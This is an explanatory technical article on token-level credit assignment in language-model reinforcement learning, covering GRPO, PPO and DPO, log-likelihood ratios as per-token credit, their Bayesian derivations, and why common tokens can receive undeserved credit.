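# Log-likelihood ratios as token-level credit in language model training, and why frequent tokens can be wrongly rewarded

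## Token credit and the log-ratio shortcut

Token-level credit assignment is the problem of deciding how much each token, usually a word or part of a word, contributed to the whole text's score. It arises in the later stages of training a language model, when people or automatic checks score complete answers and an algorithm has to turn each score into adjustments at every token. One solution that needs little computation compares each token's probability under two models, or under one model with two different prompts, and treats the logarithm of the ratio as that token's share of the score. Sometimes this picks out the tokens that decided the answer, but at other times it rewards tokens that appear in nearly every answer, right or wrong.

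A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary; the software draws one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole response $y$ of $T$ tokens is therefore a product,

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\cdot \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_{<T}),$$

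where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$ and $\theta$ for the model's adjustable parameters. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum with one term per token, and token credit is largely a matter of bookkeeping on those terms. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, supplies the rest of the vocabulary: the model is a *policy*, a rule for choosing the next action, and each token is an action.

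### From one score to many updates

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard recipe. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between responses and fit a *reward model* to them. Finally, they let the model being trained, called the *policy*, write responses, score those with the reward model and adjust the policy toward higher scores. For mathematics and code, the reward model is often replaced by a *verifier*, a program that checks the final answer or runs unit tests. Both give a single score for the whole response. Many versions of the recipe also keep a *reference model*, a fixed earlier copy of the policy, and penalize the policy for drifting far from it.

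The basic update moves each token's log-probability in proportion to a multiplier $A_t$, the token's *advantage*. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment, Zhang (2026) writes the advantage as $Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t)$, which is the expected reward once the token is in place minus the expected reward just before it, averaged over whatever the policy might have written there. *Token credit* is a looser term for any share of a response's reward or blame that a method assigns to one token, whether or not that share approximates an advantage.

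Three algorithms dominate the discussion, and they fill in the multiplier differently. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) maximizes

$$J_{\text{PPO}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the version of the policy that wrote the response. The clipping stops the update once a token's probability has already moved by more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ in the desired direction. Since $\rho_t$ is itself a ratio of token probabilities, it is easy to mistake for credit. It only corrects for the policy's having changed since it wrote the text; the credit sits in $A_t$. PPO gets $A_t$ from a value network, a further copy of the model that predicts the eventual reward at each token. In an illustration of Lambert's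 the prediction climbs from 0.45 at the first token to 0.73 at the last, and the actual reward is 0.73, so the advantage shrinks from 0.28 to zero along the response.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the value network and saves the memory it would occupy. It samples $G$ responses to the same prompt, collects their rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, and sets

$$A_{i,t} = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)} \quad \text{for every token } t \text{ of response } i,$$

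then feeds this number into PPO's clipped objective. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on $t$. This is *uniform credit*.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model. It takes a preferred response $y^{w}$ and a rejected one $y^{l}$ and minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{w}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{w}\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{l}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{l}\mid x)}\right),$$

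averaged over many such pairs. Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how firmly training holds the policy to the reference model. Differentiating the loss gives every token of the preferred response the same upward multiplier and every token of the rejected response the same downward one, so the update is as uniform as GRPO's. The trained model need not be: some tokens end up much likelier than they were under the reference model and others hardly move. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, read those differences as credit that DPO has learned without anyone labelling a token.

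### One wrong word

*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) describes a model that was translating a question into SQL, the standard database query language, and queried a nonexistent table called "telefone". The reference answer used "phone". Suppose the query was "SELECT name FROM telefone WHERE id = 7", each word or symbol is one token, and three other samples were identical except that they used the correct table name. The rewards are then 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43. GRPO gives every token in the correct queries +0.58 and every token in the faulty one −1.73. Seven of the faulty query's eight tokens are fine, but they receive the same penalty as "telefone".

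The harm is greater for correct tokens that come after the mistake, though. All four queries open with "SELECT name FROM", so on the first update the three pushes of +0.58 cancel the single push of −1.73. But "WHERE id = 7" follows "telefone" only in the failed response, so GRPO pushes down four correct tokens in that context with the full −1.73. Because both contexts share the model's parameters, the rewards for the same words after "phone" offset some of this, but not necessarily all of it.

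Uniform credit works less well as responses get longer, because cancellation requires responses to share their exact opening, and two long chains of reasoning diverge within a sentence or so. Zhang puts the average response of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, at about 23,000 tokens on the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025) add in *KTAE* that wrong responses often make their first error only in the final steps, in which case uniform credit penalizes nearly all of the response's tokens for an error that came after them. Similarly, when a response succeeds because of one correct step in the middle, GRPO reinforces the preamble and filler as much as that step. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) notes this in a remark on its proof that the credit is uniform.

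Uniform credit is still correct on average. Lambert notes that the leave-one-out method, a close relative of GRPO that also gives every token one shared number, keeps the gradient estimate unbiased. Over enough samples, the filler tokens' undeserved rewards and penalties cancel out. But they add noise, so training needs more samples and more computation. A fair test of any finer signal is whether it removes more noise than it adds bias.

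### The shortcut

The direct way to measure a token's advantage is to stop the response after that token, have the policy complete it many times, and compare the success rate with the rate from one token earlier. With eight continuations at each position, a 1,000-token response requires 8,000 generations for a single training example. Process reward models, which score intermediate steps, avoid these generations while the policy trains, but they need to learn from either human step labels or a large set of such continuations.

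A log-ratio costs far less. For a token $y_t$ that the policy has already written, it is

$$\ell_t = \log p_1(y_t \mid y_{<t}) - \log p_2(y_t \mid y_{<t}),$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are two distributions over the next token, each given the same preceding tokens. If the token's probability is 0.02 under $p_2$ and 0.30 under $p_1$, the log-ratio is 2.7; if it goes from 0.90 to 0.95, the log-ratio is 0.05. Negative values mark tokens that $p_1$ makes less likely.

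Practitioners choose the two distributions in two main ways. One is to compare the trained policy with its reference model, as Rafailov and colleagues do with the output of DPO, scaling the log-ratio by $\beta$. Reinforced Token Optimization, summarized in *ARCA* (2026), uses these DPO log-ratios as per-token rewards in PPO. The other is to use the same model with two different prompts. The model writes a response to the original prompt, then re-scores it under an *informed context*, which adds feedback such as the correct answer or a test result. *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies this version, with feedback such as a compiler error or a known solution.

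Both sets of probabilities can be computed with forward passes alone, where a forward pass is one run of the model over a text. Generating 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 sequential steps, whereas one pass over a finished text returns the probabilities of all its tokens at once. Training software usually has one of the two sets already, so the extra computation is usually one pass, and at most two. *Using Experience Twice* (2026) scores each response using the same policy with and without a grading rubric in the prompt, then adds a small multiple of the difference to the GRPO advantage. This requires no further sampling or token labels.

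The log-ratio is also attractive in theory. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the policy's true next-token distributions given eventual success and given eventual failure, the log-ratio equals how much the token changes the log-odds of success. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) derives this identity from Bayes' rule, but warns that a prompt containing the word "correct" does not necessarily produce the success distribution. Zhang classifies policy ratios as proxies until someone has calibrated them against actual continuations or interventions, which seems the right default.

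### Frequent, surprising, discriminative

Much confusion about token credit comes from running together three properties. A token is *frequent* if it occurs often across responses. It is *surprising* if the model gave it a low probability at that position; the usual measure is surprisal, $-\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, and the average surprisal over everything the model might have written there is the position's entropy. A token is *discriminative* if its presence separates good responses from bad ones. Frequency belongs to a word in a body of text, surprise to a word in one place, and discrimination to a word in relation to an outcome. They come apart in most of the possible combinations:

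| Token in its place | Frequent | Surprising | Discriminative |
|---|---|---|---|
| "import" at the top of a Python program | yes | no | no |
| "The" opening a sentence that could have begun in a dozen ways | yes | yes | no |
| "not" in "n is not prime", where the model leaned the other way | yes | yes | yes |
| "6" in $2^6$, after a correct count of six coin tosses | yes | no | yes |
| "telefone" in the faulty query | no | yes | yes |
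| an unusual but harmless variable name | no | yes | no |

Down-weighting all common words is risky because some of the most common words in English reverse the meaning of a sentence, as the third row shows.

Sun and colleagues test directly whether a token distinguishes right responses from wrong ones by counting how many of each contain it. Suppose a policy writes sixteen responses to a probability problem, eight right and eight wrong. "First" appears in all sixteen, so its presence carries no information about correctness. "Complement" appears in seven of the right responses and one of the wrong ones. If the word were unrelated to correctness, the probability of exactly this split would be about 0.5%. These counts are invented, but Sun and colleagues report that their method separates words such as "First" and "denote" from words such as "complement" and "ratio". The counts are less reliable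 in small groups. With four right and four wrong responses, and a hundred irrelevant tokens that each occur in four of the eight, about three tokens will by chance appear in all the right responses and none of the wrong ones, or the reverse.

Corpus linguists call the same problem keyness: whether a word is significantly more frequent in one collection of texts than in another. Standard tests treat each token as an independent draw, but corpora are samples of whole texts, and *Assessing Keyness using Permutation Tests* (2023) points out that word frequencies therefore vary far more than the tests assume. Likewise, a correct response that repeats "triangle" forty times is one piece of evidence, and the contingency table in KTAE counts each response only once.

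Surprise is a poor measure of a token's importance, but several methods use it as one because it is the easiest property to get from a model. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) argues that entropy can be high at stylistic or ambiguous words that have little bearing on correctness. *CAST* (2026), a method for training one model on the predictions of another, weights tokens partly by uncertainty. In the paper's analysis of one recorded response, spaces received 1.58 times the credit they would get under uniform weighting, digits and operators received 0.30 times, and the digits and operator in a $2^6$ received effectively none.

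*How Much, Then Where* (2026) tests this by replacing tokens in the actions of an agent in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks in text, with others of the same part of speech and measuring how much the agent's results suffer. When the tokens were grouped by surprisal, the damage differed between groups by 4.8 points for actions with positive credit, and surprisal identified the important tokens barely better than chance. Grouping them by the method's own credit gave a difference of 13.7 points, or 10.2 after matching for surprisal. This is evidence against using surprisal alone, though the method's developers ran the test themselves, in only one environment, and even the matched credit score separated important tokens only modestly (0.62, where 0.5 is chance).

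A token can matter in two senses, and the "6" matters in only one of them. Changing it would make the answer wrong, but its advantage is close to zero. $V$ averages over what the policy would have written at that position, so if the policy writes "6" 99 times in 100, writing it again hardly changes the expected reward. The model made the decisive choice earlier, when it counted the tosses. If it had miscounted, it would have written $2^5$ with equal confidence. A token can therefore distinguish right responses from wrong ones while only reflecting an earlier choice, and a credit signal that ignores such a token may be correct.

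Surprise also affects training separately, through the size of the gradient. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own raw score in the model's output layer is $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. If two tokens with probabilities 0.99 and 0.10 receive identical credit, the gradient on the second token's raw score is ninety times as large. *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (2026) describes how the gradients of rare tokens can overshadow the updates to probable ones. Misplaced credit on a near-certain token therefore does less harm than the same credit on a common word where many other words could fit, such as the "The" in the table.

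A log-ratio measures none of the three properties. It is the difference in a token's surprisal between two distributions, so a word that is equally common under both scores zero. This is why a log-ratio might find the tokens that matter. A closely related measure does so in the SQL case, where adding the database's error message to the prompt changes the model's predictions mostly at "telefone". But Shen and colleagues show a coding response in which "import" and the phrase "To solve this problem efficiently" receive as much credit as the choice of algorithm. In both cases, a model processed its own text again with feedback added. When does a log-ratio find the tokens that made a response good, rather than tokens that are merely common?

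## What the log-ratio measures when its assumptions hold

When its assumptions hold exactly, a log-ratio gives zero credit to any token that leaves the chance of a good outcome unchanged, however often the token appears. Two derivations give this result, one for the ratio of a trained policy to its reference model and one for the ratio of a token's probability with knowledge of the outcome to its probability without it. They show which assumptions have to fail before a word like "import" can get credit just for being common.

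### A trained policy against its reference model

Rafailov and colleagues write $s_t$ for the state before token $y_t$, which is the prompt plus the tokens so far. Each token earns a reward $r(s_t, y_t)$, which may be zero everywhere except at the end. Training maximizes the total reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,y_t) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}\Big].$$

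The average of the penalized log-ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The constant $\beta$ is the one in DPO's loss.

Let $V^*(s)$ be the best value of this objective that any policy can reach from state $s$ onward, penalties included, with $V^* = 0$ once the response has ended. At state $s_t$ the policy has to choose probabilities that maximize

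$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s_t)\Big[r(s_t,a) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s_t)}\Big],$$

where $s_{t+1}$ is the state after appending $a$. Without the penalty, all the probability would go to the best token. With it, the best policy multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the token's worth:

$$\pi^*(a\mid s_t) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s_t)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(s_t,a)+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t)}{\beta}\Big).$$

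The $V^*(s_t)$ in the exponent is exactly the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives the result:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)} = r(s_t,y_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t).$$

The right-hand side is an advantage, which is the token's immediate reward plus the change in expected future reward. Unlike the value function in an ordinary advantage, $V^*$ subtracts the penalties and assumes that the optimal policy generates the rest of the response.

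When the token credits are summed over a response, the value terms cancel in pairs, leaving the total reward minus $V^*(s_0)$, the value of the prompt. *T-REG* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the same relation in rearranged form, with the total reward equal to the sum of the token credits plus the prompt's value. The prompt's value cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt, but not when the prompts differ, so a total of 2 on one prompt and 1 on another is no evidence that the first response was better.

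### What preference labels leave open

In the usual model of human preferences, the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between the responses' total rewards. Labels on whole responses therefore constrain these totals, and many different sets of token rewards add up to the same totals.

Suppose people prefer "The answer is 4" to "The answer is 5". One reward function gives 1 to "4" and 0 to every other token. Another gives 7 to "The", 0 to "answer" and "is", −6 to "4" and −7 to "5". Both functions give the responses totals of 1 and 0, so they predict the same preferences. No number of preference labels on these responses could distinguish the two functions, even though the second gives its highest reward to "The".

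The general form of this freedom is *potential-based shaping*:

$$r'(s_t,y_t) = r(s_t,y_t) + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t),$$

where the potential $\Phi$ can be any function of the state that is zero at the end of a response. Its terms cancel along the response and leave only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which all responses to the prompt share. Shaping also leaves the optimal policy unchanged, a result that Rafailov and colleagues take from a 1999 proof by Ng and colleagues. The converse holds for text too. Since a growing response never returns to an earlier state, any two token rewards whose totals differ only by a constant for each prompt are shaped versions of each other. Even unlimited preference labels would therefore fix the token rewards only up to a potential.

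DPO picks one version through its normalization. Its token reward is $\beta\log\pi - \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and both sets of probabilities sum to one in every state, so the reward has to satisfy

$$\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta} = 1 \quad\text{for every state } s.$$

Only one shaped version of a given reward does so, the one whose potential is $V^*$. The condition also limits positive credit, though not negative credit. Because $\pi$ cannot exceed 1, no token can receive more than $-\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$. With $\beta = 1$, a token to which the reference model assigns probability 0.5 can receive at most 0.69, and one with probability 0.99 at most 0.01. This rules out the credit of 7 for "The" unless $\beta$ is very large.

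The normalization is a convention, but a sensible one, because it credits each token with how much it changes the predicted outcome. It does not identify which words the labelers had in mind.

### One model, with and without the outcome

The other derivation needs no training objective. Let $z$ be some information about how the response turned out. By the definition of conditional probability, the joint probability of $z$ and the next token has two factorizations:

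$$P(y_t\mid s_t,z)\,P(z\mid s_t) = P(z\mid s_t,y_t)\,P(y_t\mid s_t).$$

Dividing and taking logarithms gives

$$\ell_t = \log\frac{P(y_t\mid s_t,z)}{P(y_t\mid s_t)} = \log\frac{P(z\mid s_t,y_t)}{P(z\mid s_t)}.$$

Two forward passes supply the middle expression. The right-hand one is the quantity of interest, the change that the token makes to the log-probability of $z$. Shen and colleagues prove this as a theorem about feedback, and it covers every token in the vocabulary, including those the model did not write. Along the tokens it did write, the terms cancel again:

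$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t = \log\frac{P(z\mid x,y)}{P(z\mid x)}.$$

This sum is the *pointwise mutual information* between the response and $z$, which measures how much more likely $z$ is given the prompt and response than given the prompt alone.

Let $z$ be the event that the response succeeds. Then $P(z\mid s_t)$ is the policy's success probability $V(s_t)$, $P(z\mid s_t,y_t)$ is its success probability $Q(s_t,y_t)$ after choosing token $y_t$, and the log-ratio is $\log(Q/V)$. *Localizing Credit at the Divergence* (2026) treats this log-ratio as the ideal token credit because it is positive exactly when the token raises the chance of passing the verifier.

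A finished response has either passed or failed, so its success probability is 1 or 0. If the policy solves a quarter of its attempts at a prompt, the token credits of every successful response add up to $-\log 0.25 = 1.39$, regardless of length. In a failed response, the token that makes success impossible gets a credit of minus infinity. The token advantages add up to 0.75 for a successful response and −0.25 for a failed one.

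### Three possible next tokens

Suppose that at some point in a response, the policy has a 0.40 chance of success and three possible next tokens. Token A raises that chance, token B lowers it, and a filler word leaves it unchanged.

| Token | Probability | Success afterwards | Log-ratio | Advantage | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.70 | +0.56 | +0.30 | +1.25 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.10 | −1.39 | −0.30 | −1.79 |
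| filler | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Among the continuations that eventually succeed, A follows 44% of the time instead of 25%, B 6% instead of 25%, and the filler still 50%. The log-ratios come from those pairs. Since $Q/V = e^{\ell}$, the advantage follows directly:

$$A = Q - V = V\,(e^{\ell} - 1) = 0.40\,(e^{\ell}-1).$$

For A this is $0.40 \times (1.75 - 1) = 0.30$, and for B it is $0.40\times(0.25-1) = -0.30$.

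The filler is the most common of the three tokens, and its log-ratio is exactly zero. A helps as much as B hurts, but B's penalty is two and a half times A's reward because the log-ratio is not linear in the advantage. *Can We Trust the Teacher?* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) states the general result that the ideal log-ratio always has the same sign as the advantage but not the same size.

The distortion matters when training uses the log-ratio as a weight. Moving one percentage point of probability from B to the filler raises the success rate by 0.3 points, and so does moving one from the filler to A, but the log-ratio differs by 1.39 between the first pair of tokens and by 0.56 between the second. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* proves that differences in a score are proportional to these changes in success rate only if the score equals a constant plus a positive multiple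 of $Q$, with the same constant and multiplier for every token at that position. The exponential $e^\ell$ has this form, unlike the log-ratio $\ell$ itself.

Even the exponential is comparable only between tokens at the same position, because the factor $V$ changes along the response. A token that raises the success probability from 0.1 to 0.2 has the same log-ratio, 0.69, as one that raises it from 0.4 to 0.8, though its advantage is 0.10 rather than 0.40. The log-ratio therefore gives relatively more credit to improvements from a low base. Multiplying by $V$ would fix this, but it requires estimating $V$ in the middle of a response, which is the computationally intensive step the shortcut was supposed to avoid.

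The three advantages average to zero when weighted by how often the policy writes each token, but the log-ratios average to −0.21 under the same weighting. Shen and colleagues prove that the log-ratios' average can never be positive. Subtracting this average, a common way to reduce noise, would therefore give the filler a credit of +0.21 even though it contributes nothing. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* describes the same upward shift in a score centered this way, which can make a token's small negative score positive.

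The last column, the change in log-odds, comes from comparing success with failure instead of with no information. *AgentOPSD* (2026) uses this form as the ideal credit for an agent's whole turn, then approximates it using two prompts, one with a relevant skill and one without. Swapping the success and failure labels only reverses the signs of the change in log-odds, but the change is still not linear in the advantage.

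When the informed context contains the actual outcome and that outcome was a failure, the log-ratio measures how much a token raised the chance of failing, which is −0.69 for A and +0.41 for B. A positive value therefore counts against the token, and adding it to the reward unchanged would reinforce the mistake.

### The older idea behind it

In *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) worked out the same ratio for reinforcement learning in general, before anyone applied it to language models. They asked how relevant a past action was, given what happened, instead of the usual question of how an action affects the future. Their *hindsight distribution* $h(a\mid s,Z)$ is the probability that the policy took action $a$ in state $s$, given that it then received total reward $Z$. If the action had nothing to do with the reward, $h$ equals $\pi$ and their ratio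 is 1. The log-ratio with known success is the logarithm of $h/\pi$.

They also showed how to get from the ratio to the advantage. When the average runs over responses that begin with the token in question,

$$A(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(1-\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{h(a\mid s,Z)}\Big)Z\Big].$$

With a reward of 1 for success, token A receives $0.70\times(1-0.25/0.4375) = 0.30$ and token B receives $0.10\times(1-0.25/0.0625) = -0.30$, as before. An equivalent version averages $(h/\pi - 1)Z$ over everything the policy might write from that point, which gives $0.40\,(e^\ell-1)$, as in the example. This version needs less data because a response in which the policy wrote A also contributes to the estimate for B.

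As *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains, this kind of credit is attractive because actions with no effect on reaching a reward get no update. But an action's effect depends on what the policy tends to do after it. If a model reasons more carefully after writing "First" than after writing "So", then "First" raises its chance of success and deserves some credit, even if the word looks unimportant. The exact theory gives a common word zero credit only if the word does not change the chance of success.

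Harutyunyan and colleagues obtained $h$ by training a predictor on the policy's own experience to identify which action the policy took, given the state and the outcome. They tested the method on small diagnostic problems, with 100 runs for each result, and it generally learned faster than a standard policy-gradient method. But in a task with a delayed reward and noise along the way, the version that conditions on total reward did about as well as the standard method, because it had to learn to predict the noise.

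*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) puts the outcome into the prompt instead of using a predictor, and relies on the language model's general knowledge to adjust its probabilities. This takes far less compute, but a predictor fitted to the policy's experience approaches the true hindsight distribution as the data grow, while nothing in the prompting method makes the model's probabilities approach it.

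### How the penalty connects the two derivations

The two derivations give the same credit in a limiting case. Take the policy of the three-token example as the reference model, and let the only reward be 1 for success at the end. The optimal value then has a closed form,

$$V^*(s) = \beta\log\big(1 - p(s) + p(s)\,e^{1/\beta}\big),$$

where $p(s)$ is the reference model's chance of success from state $s$. Putting 0.40, 0.70 and 0.10 into it gives the credits that a perfectly trained policy would show:

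| $\beta$ | A: log-ratio | B: log-ratio | A: $\beta\,\times$ log-ratio | B: $\beta\,\times$ log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.03 | −0.03 | +0.30 | −0.31 |
| 1 | +0.27 | −0.36 | +0.27 | −0.36 |
| 0.1 | +0.56 | −1.39 | +0.06 | −0.14 |

With a strong penalty, $\beta$ times the log-ratio is close to the ordinary advantage. With a weak penalty, the log-ratio itself is close to $\log(Q/V)$, because the optimal policy is close to the reference model conditioned on success. So $\beta$ affects both the scale of the credit and how much more a drop in the chance of success counts than an equal rise. The filler gets zero credit at every value of $\beta$.

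### Is the policy optimal?

The first derivation assumes that training has reached the optimum. The equation holds algebraically for any language model, because Rafailov and colleagues prove that every language model is the optimal policy for some token reward. But that reward may not be the one the labels reflect.

DPO's loss depends only on the summed log-ratios of the two responses. If the responses open with the same tokens, those tokens cancel. After the responses diverge, the loss is the same however each sum is divided among the remaining tokens. In theory, normalization determines the division, but only if the total reward of every possible continuation is known. A preference dataset typically contains only two continuations per prompt, so the credit each token receives also depends on how the network generalizes. Zhou and colleagues similarly complain that DPO's token rewards often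 lack direct guidance. Rafailov and colleagues give a few encouraging examples of summaries where the credit picked out deliberately inserted errors, but they present these as qualitative observations.

### Do the two passes share one joint distribution?

The second derivation treats the model's predictions with and without $z$ as conditionals of a single joint distribution, which training does not guarantee. If the assumption holds, the uninformed probabilities must be a weighted average of the informed ones, which can be checked. In the example, A has probability 0.44 given success and 0.125 given failure, and weighting these by 0.40 and 0.60 gives its uninformed probability of 0.25. Suppose instead that a prompt announcing a correct response and a prompt announcing an incorrect one both raised the filler's probability from 0.50 to 0.60, perhaps because both make the model write more formally.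 Any weighted average of the informed probabilities would then be 0.60, not 0.50, and the filler would receive +0.18 whatever the outcome.

Shen and colleagues checked this by giving two models 100 multiple-choice questions each in materials science. They ran each question once without a hint and once with each possible hint of the form "the correct answer is B", then tested whether the unhinted probabilities of the four letters were a mixture of the hinted ones. The probabilities fit a mixture to within 0.001 on all 100 questions for Qwen3-8B and on 80 for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct.

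This is weak support. Qwen3-8B typically gave about 99% to whichever letter the hint named, and almost any set of four probabilities is a mixture of four distributions that each put nearly all their probability on one letter, so the test was hard to fail. The test also covers only the final answer letter, but credit assignment depends on the assumption holding in the middle of the reasoning. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that limit and call the assumption a modeling interpretation.

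When the answer is known, the question determines the correct letter and nothing the model writes can change it, so the true log-ratio would be zero at every token. The computed log-ratio instead measures a change in the model's implied belief about the answer, which may track success but is a different quantity.

Shen and colleagues derive two conditions under which other feedback can replace success and still rank tokens the same way. The feedback must depend on the token only through whether the response succeeds, and it must be more likely after success than after failure. For example, with a checker that approves 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, the three log-ratios become +0.36, −0.58 and 0. Richer feedback, such as an error message, usually breaks the first condition because it describes the particular response. In the SQL case, a true posterior given the message "no such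 table: telefone" would make "telefone" almost certain, since only that word produces the message. A model that uses the message as a correction makes the word less likely. The correction is the more useful signal, but it is not the Bayesian quantity in the theorem.

Li and colleagues split the resulting error into two parts. The first is misjudgment, the gap between the informed model's average prediction and the true success-conditioned prediction. The second is variation caused by how the privileged information is presented. Both are added to the ideal log-ratio, which is zero for a filler token, so all of that token's credit is error.

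*Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives an example in which the error reverses a ranking. Feedback raises the probability of the correct token from 95% to 98% and that of a wrong one from 1% to 1.2%. The log-ratios are 0.03 and 0.18, so the wrong token gets more credit. If the informed probabilities were conditional on success, those numbers would mean that the wrong token leads to success more often than the correct one. The two passes are therefore inconsistent with each other, and the logarithm makes the problem worse by magnifying small changes in small probabilities.

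Whole responses are a harsher test of the assumption. With exact success and failure distributions, the token credits of a successful response sum to a positive number and those of a failed one to minus infinity, so the score should separate the two perfectly. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* reports that, for gpt-oss-20b on the 2025 AIME, a correct response scored higher than an incorrect one 50.5% of the time, which is about chance. For Qwen3-8B on biology questions, with the correct answer in the prompt, the figure was 81% to 92%. The experiments differ in model, subject and type of context, so they cannot show which of these caused the gap, but the assumption evidently ranges from useless to fairly good.

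### Has the reference stayed the same?

The Bayes identity also requires the same model to make both predictions. For stability, many implementations compute the informed probabilities with a slowly updated copy of the policy. Shen and colleagues show that the log-ratio then equals the credit under the copy plus an extra term, $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t) - \log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)$, which does not depend on the feedback. If the policy now writes the filler with probability 0.60 and the copy still has it at 0.50, the term adds −0.18 to the filler's credit whatever the outcome. The term stays small while the copy follows the policy closely.

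When the log-ratio compares a trained policy with its reference model, a token gets zero credit if both models give it the same probability, so the zero point depends on the reference. Rafailov and colleagues point out that developers often make the reference by first training on the preferred responses. The average log-ratio over text from that reference equals minus the KL divergence between the two models, which is negative whenever they differ. Even the preferred responses then have negative credit on average, so a negative value on one of their tokens doesn't show that the token is a mistake. If developers replace the reference partway through training, the zero point changes, and credits from before and after the change are not on the same scale.

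## Credit from a trained model and its reference

To get token credit from preference data, developers start with two copies of one language model. They freeze one as the reference model and train the other, either on preferences or on labels that mark each response right or wrong. Then they run both copies over a response, subtract the log-probabilities and multiply by $\beta$:

$$r_t = \beta\big[\log \pi_\phi(y_t\mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)\big].$$

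The trained copy $\pi_\phi$ is the *scorer*. It has its own symbol because it is often a different model from the policy $\pi_\theta$ that the credit will train. At the optimum of the scorer's training, the log-likelihood ratio between the scorer and its reference is an advantage. In practice, training stops short of the optimum, so the quality of the credit has to be tested empirically.

### The same quantity as a penalty

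PPO training for language models usually computes this log-ratio already, with the policy in place of the scorer. It subtracts $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from each token's reward to keep the policy near the reference. This penalty is the credit formula with the opposite sign, so a policy cannot usefully supply its own credit this way. The two cancel at equal $\beta$, and if the credit has the larger coefficient, the policy earns reward for every token it has already made more likely, for whatever reason.

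Reinforced Token Optimization, which Zhong and colleagues published in 2025, therefore takes its credit from a separate model trained with DPO. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, give its token reward as the $r_t$ above. Combined with the usual penalty, each token earns

$$\beta_1\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)} - \beta_2\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}.$$

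When $\beta_1=\beta_2$, the reference terms cancel and leave $\beta\log(\pi_\phi/\pi_\theta)$. Its average over text the policy generates is highest when the policy equals the scorer, so with no other reward, PPO would use a lot of computation to reproduce the DPO model. Making $\beta_1$ larger than $\beta_2$ gives an exaggerated version of that model. The policy can learn what the DPO model has not learned only from another reward, such as a verifier's result at the end of the response, and the token credit can at best speed up that learning.

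### Planted errors

Rafailov and colleagues checked by eye whether such credit finds mistakes. They used DPO to train Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on ranked summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, someone asks whether to negotiate a job offer. They changed the offer in the correct summary from 38k for an entry-level position to 250k for a management position, then colored each token by its credit. The altered words stood out, and the credit on the rest hardly changed. The second error was visible even though it came after the first.

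The demonstration is only qualitative and does not measure how often the credit finds errors or flags harmless words. Both planted errors are also surprising in context, so the credit may reflect surprise rather than error. A test with an equally surprising but accurate word would have distinguished the two.

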